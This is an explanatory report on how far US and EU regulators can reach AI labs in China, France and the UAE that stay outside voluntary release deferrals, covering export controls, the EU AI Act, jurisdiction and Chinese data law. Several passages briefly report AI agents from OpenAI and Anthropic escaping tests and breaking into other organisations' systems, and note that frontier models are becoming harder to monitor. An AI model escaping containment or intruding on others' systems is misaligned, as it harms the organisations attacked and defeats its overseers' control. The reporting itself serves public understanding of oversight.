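# How far Western regulators can reach AI labs in China, France, the UAE and elsewhere that do not join voluntary release deferrals

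## Release deferrals and what gives a regulator power over a lab

A voluntary release deferral is a developer's choice to hold back a finished AI model, usually for testing, either alone or under an arrangement with a government or other developers. In 2026 leading US companies began to do this with their frontier models, the general AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that the San Francisco company Anthropic announced in April. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that US officials wanted to test such models, and to let hospitals, banks and utilities use them for defence, before everyone else had them.

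A deferral binds only the developers who agree to it or can be made to comply. Several developers of advanced models have not agreed: Mistral in France, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, and the makers of the Falcon and K2 models in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They are outside labs, meaning that they take part in no US-led deferral or pre-release review. Outside labs can still be subject to Western law, and Mistral, for example, has to obey EU law in full. A Western regulator's power over a lab whose offices, engineers and computers are in another country differs a good deal from lab to lab.

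### Review before release, slower development and a legal wait

Talk of American AI companies "slowing down" in 2026 refers to a government review of finished models, two appeals for slower development, and a proposed law on how companies use their newest models internally. These involve different participants and differ in how binding they are.

The review comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days run before the partners get the model, and the public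 usually gets it after them, so the delay to public release can be longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

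Developers choose whether to take part. By early May, OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had already signed testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, according to an unsigned blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration negotiated with companies over the summer about timelines and who would get new models in the US and abroad. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and then declined to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers, according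 to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Some of the framework's contents have become public. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies submit closed models, which they keep on their own servers. Once released, open-weight models are not covered; their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run them. A source told Axios that companies join to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that". This description of the incentive seems right, and it explains the absence of Chinese labs better than the framework's terms do.

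The appeals of July and September were about the speed of development, and neither delayed a model's release. In July more than a thousand people at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its central complaint, that society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to pace the whole field. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development and made no promise on behalf of their employers, which they had no authority to do.

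Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to accepting the evaluators, but his other proposals depended on other companies and governments. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported that Amodei asked the US government to mediate or permit talks between competitors, because agreeing to slow down may break antitrust law. Constantin also noted that the essay never mentions Europe, where the law has since August 2025 required much of what Amodei wanted from the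 most capable models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the call within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented. Such endorsements are easy to give and are not binding.

The proposed law is the newest piece. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for US frontier companies, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to build the next one. Amodei has in mind 60 to 90 days, a figure that Parekh takes from Reuters. This wait is easy to mistake for a release deferral. It would restrict what a company does with a model in its own laboratory,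 and on its own terms it would not stop the company from selling that model the day training ends. (Other parts of the plan would let the government or licensed testers block a release.)

Anthropic meanwhile took three steps on its own, which Amodei calls experiments. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights against theft and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Finally, it stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Only this last step is a voluntary release deferral in the strict sense.

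Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Labs that do not join deferrals therefore limit how long a cautious company thinks it can wait. Parekh notes that the November essay puts the US lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. On those figures, each 60 to 90 day wait would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead if Chinese labs kept their pace. But *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing US companies would slow China as well, because the American models available to Chinese competitors would be less capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. None of these writers has established how fast the lead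 would shrink.

By the same arithmetic, outside labs seem to weaken a 30-day review less than its critics might expect. A lab that trails by six months cannot match the model under review within 30 days. It can release a model as good as the previous one, but the public already has that. Outside labs do more to undermine long or repeated delays, and if one of them catches up, it could undermine even a 30-day review.

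### What the US government could compel from Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licensing power, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the general release and had more safeguards, while the closely related Mythos went to selected users. The bar covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it complied that day by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the grounds for the directive. The government apparently feared a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, but Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models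 could already do what the demonstration showed.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to named parties in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the authority familiar but this letter's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world.

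The order's legal basis is open to doubt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. It also finds that the order counted remote use of a model as an export, although the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have granted the power that the order presupposed. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The head of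 BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos to return to a group of trusted partners made up of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide by 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that under the terms of the truce Anthropic would give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. In a letter seen by the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic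 broke its commitments.

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had planned an open launch. Altman announced the change as "bad news". Axios reported clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from this sequence that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and although the timing suggests that OpenAI acted out of fear, that evidence is circumstantial. But the think tank's legal argument is sound. The disclaimer in the June order limits only the part of the order that creates the framework. It does not limit export control law, which is what Lutnick used.

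The June order worked because Anthropic has its headquarters, bank accounts and managers in the United States, and defying the Commerce Department would have put all of them at risk. Anthropic also ran the models as an online service, which it could switch off. An order to the developer of an open-weight model would fail even if the developer were in California, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Western governments have neither source of power over most outside labs.

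### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into the power to make rules for people's conduct, the power to judge them in court and the power to enforce. Enforcement has the shortest reach. A parliament can write a rule that covers the whole world, and a court can often give judgment against a company that never appears. But to seize money, search an office, arrest someone or shut down a system, officials need access to the money, office, person or system.

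States usually base their authority to make rules on one of a few grounds. The plainest is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, including what a foreign company sells there. Nationality lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so the United States can forbid an American engineer in Abu Dhabi to do certain work. A third ground is the effect that conduct abroad has within the state. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, a US appeals court held that American antitrust law could apply to a deal that foreign companies had made abroad if they meant it to affect US imports and it did. Laws that apply to people, companies or conduct outside the state that made them have extraterritorial reach. Such laws are common, and many foreign companies obey them.

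The classic case on the limits of a state's power abroad arose in August 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a court convicted him. France protested, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey. The judges said that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it. Turkey was entitled to try the officer because the harm fell on a Turkish ship, and it was able to do so because he had landed in Turkey. Later treaties changed the law on collisions, but the limit on enforcement still holds.

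Courts will often collect an ordinary commercial debt for a foreign creditor, but they have traditionally refused to enforce foreign fines. US Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." China's Commerce Ministry can also forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers to overreach, under rules it issued in 2021. The EU has had a comparable statute since 1996, aimed at certain US sanctions. If a European authority fines a lab in Hangzhou that has no money in Europe, it therefore has no obvious way to collect, even though its decision is valid.

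The June order covered foreigners everywhere, but the Commerce Department enforced it against a single company in San Francisco. Regulators who want to reach a foreign lab generally do something similar, by looking for a person or thing in their own jurisdiction that the lab needs.

### What a regulator can still hold

When the lab itself is abroad, there are six places to look.

- Access to the market. A regulator can attach conditions to sales on its territory and shut out a lab that ignores them. The threat is worth as much as the lab's business there, which for a developer that gives its weights away may be very little.
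- Local assets and staff. A subsidiary, a bank account or a sales office gives the authorities something to fine, freeze or search. A lab can avoid the exposure by not opening one.
- Users. A government can forbid its own agencies and contractors to use a model, and can usually make that stick. Policing private people who run a downloaded copy on their own machines is much harder.
- Distributors. App stores, cloud companies and the websites that host weights are often American firms within easy reach of US law. They can remove a model from their own services, though not the copies that people already have.
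- Suppliers. Advanced AI depends on chips and rented computing power, much of it from American companies or made with American technology. Some developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones. Restrictions here can slow a lab down before it has a model to release.
- The lab's own government. It can give the lab the kind of order that Anthropic received. A foreign regulator can only ask for one, or offer something in exchange.

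A measure's power to delay a release depends largely on when it can be used. Market bans, fines, user bans and removals mostly come after a model is out, so they delay a release only if the lab fears them enough to wait. Suppliers and home governments can act earlier. However, supply restrictions make training slower or more expensive but leave the lab free to choose its release date, so they cannot secure a 30-day test of a finished model.

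### The outside labs

The labs differ in ownership and in what they publish, and both affect which of these kinds of power are useful to a regulator. Where a lab replaces its models every few months, the table lists the model family rather than a specific version.

| Lab | Country | Owner | Leading model or family | Weights | Response to US-led deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | Founders and private investors | Mistral | Open and closed | Takes no part; declines to slow down |
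| Alibaba | China | Stock-market company | Qwen | Open and closed | Takes no part |
| DeepSeek | China | Private; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek V series | Open | Takes no part |
| Moonshot AI | China | Founders and private investors | Kimi K3 | Open | Takes no part |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Stock-market company | GLM | Mostly open | Takes no part |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon | Open | Takes no part |
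| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | K2 | Open | Takes no part |

(The Emirati K2 has no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2, an earlier model in the Kimi line.)

The labs that take no part are in rather different situations. Mistral has stated its refusal, though US officials could in principle invite it. The White House built the framework around cooperation with its own industry, which does not include the Chinese labs. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The UAE government owns the two Emirati developers and wants American chips, so Washington can bargain with it directly.

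The labs also differ in how close they are to the frontier. The Center for American Progress counts DeepSeek and Moonshot among frontier developers but puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. A regulator worried about the next release from a lab outside the deferrals will therefore look first to China, where Western authorities have the least leverage. Mistral, by contrast, is headquartered in Paris, where EU regulators can enforce their rules against it.

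## The EU AI Act and model providers based outside Europe

The EU's AI Act goes further than any other Western law in regulating AI developers with no presence on the regulator's territory. The Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) has a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A lab in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi can owe duties to the European Commission even if it has no office or employees in Europe. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that supply these models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches.

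### When a foreign model reaches the EU market

Article 2 covers any provider that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is. A provider does this when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, so a lab cannot avoid the Act simply by giving its model away.

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how it reads these terms. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm summary Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can overrule its reading. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model is on the market once people in the EU can get it through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends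 requests to the model). On this reading, a Chinese lab that uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them, has placed the model on the EU market. The lab could contest that in court, but its case would be weak because the Act's preamble lists direct download among the ways of supplying a model.

The Emirati developers, a research institute and a university, might have a slightly stronger case for falling outside the Act. Either could argue that publishing weights for free is not a commercial activity, or that its model is excluded because it was made solely for scientific research. However, the Act's definition of a provider expressly includes public bodies, and a developer that licenses a model for business use can hardly claim that the model is solely for research.

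### When the developer excludes Europe

Some developers try to stay out of the EU. Suppose a Chinese lab supplies a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The lab normally remains the provider of the model, even though it never dealt with Germany. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines release the lab from this role only if it explicitly and unequivocally excluded distribution in the EU, including distribution in products that contain the model. In that case, the Commission treats the Singapore company as the provider of the model as well as the product.

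Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has used such a clause to exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its licence for several of its Hunyuan models. This gives the AI Office a provider that it may be able to reach, but that provider did not train the model and probably cannot describe the training data or the safety tests.

Modifying a model rarely shifts responsibility in the same way. A European company that trains Qwen further on its own data becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes. Few companies train on that scale, so for most Chinese open-weight models used in Europe, the provider with the duties is still in China.

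### What a provider has to do

A provider's basic duties under Article 53 are to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market.

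Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's label for the most capable GPAI models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce EU-wide risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft.

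| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
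| Notifying the Commission of systemic risk | No | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, offer the model free of charge, and license it so that anyone can freely use, change and pass it on. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or that impose extra terms once a product has a certain number of users. Some developers who describe their models as open would not qualify.

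The 10^25 threshold matters greatly for Chinese labs because it determines whether they have two duties or the full list. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters used for each token (a piece of text), times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, or a third of the threshold. A model that alarmed American competitors was therefore well below the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Newer Chinese models may be above it, but efficient training keeps a lab under the threshold for longer.

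The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer then loses the open-source exemptions. But designation requires a decision by officials, whereas a developer whose model crosses the threshold, or is going to, must itself notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk, but it remains subject to the duties unless the Commission agrees.

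The representative is meant to give the AI Office a contact in Europe. Representatives check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years after the model's release and hand it over on request. If they believe that the provider is breaking its obligations, they must resign and tell the AI Office why. This puts useful pressure on a lab that wants European customers, but it does not help regulators collect money from the lab, because the Act's fines for GPAI breaches fall on the provider and not on the representative.

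### The Code of Practice

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's August 2025 list had about two dozen signatories, none of them a Chinese or Emirati lab.

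Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Act applies in full to companies that don't sign. Those companies have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate and, according to the guidelines, should expect more requests for information. This is a real burden for Meta, which has a large European business, but the additional requests matter little to a lab that does not intend to answer them.

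### From a letter to a fine

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to discuss its concerns with a provider in "technical compliance dialogues" before using the Commission's formal powers. If these do not settle the matter, it can use Article 91 to formally request documents or any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline. A provider risks a fine if its answers are false or incomplete, and can expect a further request and then a fine if it does not reply.

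Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. If the model is open-weight, the office can download the weights and begin testing without requesting access. But it cannot learn from the weights what data the lab used or how well the lab guards its next model.

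Article 93 is the closest the Act comes to a power to stop a model. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

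On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about OpenAI agents that had attacked other organisations. He replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. Officials had American companies in mind, but the power covers any provider on the EU market.

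Although the Act calls these measures "requests", the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The wording does reflect how the power works, because the Commission cannot turn off a model itself and must rely on the provider to act.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of it. At a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must hear the company.

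The maximum fine under this formula varies widely among the outside labs. Alibaba reported revenue of about $137 billion for the year to March 2025, so its 3% limit would be about $4.1 billion. A young company that earns little from its models faces at most €15 million, which could still exceed everything it earned in Europe. The Emirati developers get most of their money from the government rather than from sales, so their limit would probably also be €15 million, which Abu Dhabi could easily pay.

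### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

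The Commission has not published the exact number of companies it asked for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, while some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) put the total in the dozens.

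Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials had asked labs how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model. Officials also asked how much access labs give outside evaluators, what labs do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use of a model after release. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions.

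Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and it is not publicly known whether they included any Chinese or Emirati labs. If they did, those labs probably received the copyright requests, because the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary also apply to open-source developers, though this is a guess. Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so officials were not necessarily ignoring a lab that received none.

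The outcome of the August requests is not public either. More is known about a later set, which the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after models from both companies had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

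These two companies have European customers and signed the Code, and they answered. The known record therefore shows how the Act works on firms that cooperate, but it does not yet include a case of the Commission pressing a lab that refuses.

### No approval before release

The Act does not require a lab to get permission before it releases a GPAI model. It does require some steps before release, such as appointing a representative and, for a model with systemic risk, testing it and notifying the Commission. Signatories of the Code must also give the AI Office a safety report by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. A careful company might delay its European launch until all this is ready, but it could still launch elsewhere on schedule. If it published the weights there, Europeans would soon have copies.

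It is less clear whether the Commission can step in before a model is released. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can evaluate models before release, but the text of the Act only partly supports this. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the duty to notify can arise while a model is still in training, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission had promised to explain how the duties apply during development, but *EU Commission* (2025), a review of the final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, found no significant explanation in them.

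The October questions may settle whether the Act covers models before release, since the models concerned escaped while their developers were testing them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers such a case. Stanciuc's account includes the counterargument that a company can fail in its duty to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins on this point, it will have a basis for questioning every provider, including Chinese ones, about models not yet on sale. It would still lack the power to hold back each finished model for a fixed period of testing.

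Its procedures are also slow compared with how often AI labs release models. Christoph compares the AI Office's work with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued the first fine under that law in December 2025, €120 million against the social network X, two years after opening the case. It took that long even though X has offices and users in Europe and took part in the proceedings. A lab that replaces its models every few months could release several more before a comparable case ended.

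The AI Office unit responsible for this work has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. According to an open letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU needs the means to check claims about computing power and test results. Officials can at least compare a San Francisco lab's answers with what its auditors, customers and former employees report, but they have little of that information for a lab in Beijing.

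### Collecting a fine

A Commission decision that imposes a fine is directly enforceable inside the EU. National authorities enforce it under their own procedures, much as they would a court judgment, and can seize bank accounts or other property. Outside the EU, the decision is not directly enforceable, and courts traditionally refuse to collect foreign penalties.

Alibaba is more exposed to EU enforcement than most of the other outside labs. It runs data centres in Frankfurt and sells to Europeans through AliExpress, its online marketplace. Although AliExpress has a Chinese parent company, the Commission investigated it under the Digital Services Act, and in June 2025 accepted commitments from the company and made them legally binding. If the AI Office fined Alibaba over Qwen, Alibaba would have property in Europe that could be seized and a business there that it wants to keep.

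DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less to lose in Europe. A fine might still hurt them by making European customers nervous and complicating any later expansion, but each company can decide how much that matters to it. Enforcing a fine against the Emirati developers could be harder, because the EU treaties make Commission fines enforceable against "persons other than States" and the Abu Dhabi government owns both labs. Their lawyers would likely argue that state ownership protects them, but this would probably fail because the labs are separate organisations from the government.

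The EU AI Act's requirement to appoint an authorised representative was meant to deal with labs that have no office in Europe. Open-source developers below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt. A developer that fails to appoint a representative when required adds to its breaches of the Act, none of which is easy to enforce against.

### Chinese limits on answering foreign regulators

Chinese labs may also be unable to answer the AI Office lawfully. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. Lawyers generally read the Chinese term for law enforcement to include administrative regulators, which would cover the AI Office. The law defines data as any record of information, so it covers training records,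 test results and internal emails.

The penalties make this a serious constraint. Under Article 48, a company that hands over data without approval can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000) if the consequences are serious. The authorities can then also suspend its business or revoke its licence, and can fine the managers responsible. The fines are much smaller than the EU's €15 million, but a Chinese lab facing conflicting orders will obey Beijing because it can survive losing the European market but not its Chinese business licence.

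However, the law still allows some cooperation. It applies to data stored in China, so it has less bearing on documents that a representative already holds in Europe, although other Chinese rules restrict sending some kinds of data abroad. It also allows a lab to publish a summary of its training data. And the Chinese authorities can approve disclosure. They did something similar in 2022, when the United States was threatening to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. After years of refusal, China agreed to let American inspectors examine the companies' audit papers in Hong Kong. Getting that access took a threat to something China valued and negotiations between governments.

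EU courts have been unreceptive to the argument that Chinese law prevents disclosure when a company has European subsidiaries. In April 2024 the Commission searched the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in a foreign subsidies case, and demanded emails held on servers in China. The subsidiaries objected that Chinese law stood in the way, but in August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. This was an interim ruling under a different law, and it applied to companies in Poland and the Netherlands. The ruling would help the AI Office against a lab with a European subsidiary. The Commission might win the same argument against DeepSeek, which is in Hangzhou, but still be unable to obtain the emails.

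### Weights already in circulation

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so even a willing lab could not fully carry out an order to recall an open-weight model. It could only delete the files from its own pages and change the licence for future versions. Withdrawal or recall is a serious measure against a model that runs as an online service, but it has little effect once the weights have been public for a week.

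Supporters of the Act reasonably reply that most Europeans use these models through products that a company in Europe sells or runs. The French cloud company Scaleway, for example, has offered access to Qwen models on its own servers. Such companies have European bank accounts and cannot ignore a regulator.

The Act reaches model providers based outside Europe mostly through its rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Its definitions of importer and distributor refer to systems, and the preamble states that a model alone is not a system. A business that builds a product on Kimi or Qwen has duties for that product, but the Act is much harder to apply to a website that only stores the weights. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the most demanding duties, those for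 "high-risk" systems in areas such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, might fill part of the gap for websites. It requires hosts to deal with notices of illegal content, which includes information related to an activity that breaks EU law, such as the unlawful sale of a product. A regulator could argue that this definition covers weights whose provider has defied an order under the AI Act, and then ask Hugging Face to block them in Europe. The argument is plausible but untested, and users could get round the block in minutes with a virtual private network, which disguises where a connection comes from.

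Businesses that use a foreign model can also put pressure on its developer. Those that build on a GPAI model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and Mätzler reports that the office has opened one channel for them and another for whistleblowers. A bank that needs documentation for its own compliance may choose a supplier that provides it. If enough customers do so, a Chinese lab that wants to sell to European companies has a reason to meet the Act's standards even if no one collects a fine. This incentive is strongest for Alibaba, which sells cloud services, and weakest for a lab that publishes its weights to build a reputation or to serve customers at home.

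## Mistral, a French lab that declines to slow down

Of the labs outside the voluntary deferrals, Mistral is the one Western authorities could most easily compel, and it has been the most outspoken against slowing down. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. It publishes the weights of many of its models, including its largest, Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026.

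### The European response to the September call

Amodei's 12 September call for slower development quickly won support from the heads of several US companies, but Europeans were more sceptical. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) quoted a statement from Mistral that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position". Mistral accused these companies of seeking regulation that would favour them over competitors, and noted that the risks had been clear for months.

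Mensch was blunter on 29 September, when he told CNBC that the American debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that fell short of its safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems. Mensch said companies need ways to contain agents, which can do unexpected things when given many tools, and that Mistral provides monitoring to its business customers. Mistral has no plans to slow development of its advanced models.

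Mensch therefore accepts part of the American diagnosis. He seems to think that the companies whose agents escaped should fix their containment, and that their failures give Mistral no reason to wait.

French finance minister Roland Lescure also saw self-interest in the proposal: "Making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Germany's digital ministry called it unrealistic to stop AI development when Europe needs digital sovereignty, although Amodei had asked only for a slower pace. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, warned that "arbitrary thresholds will chill open innovation".

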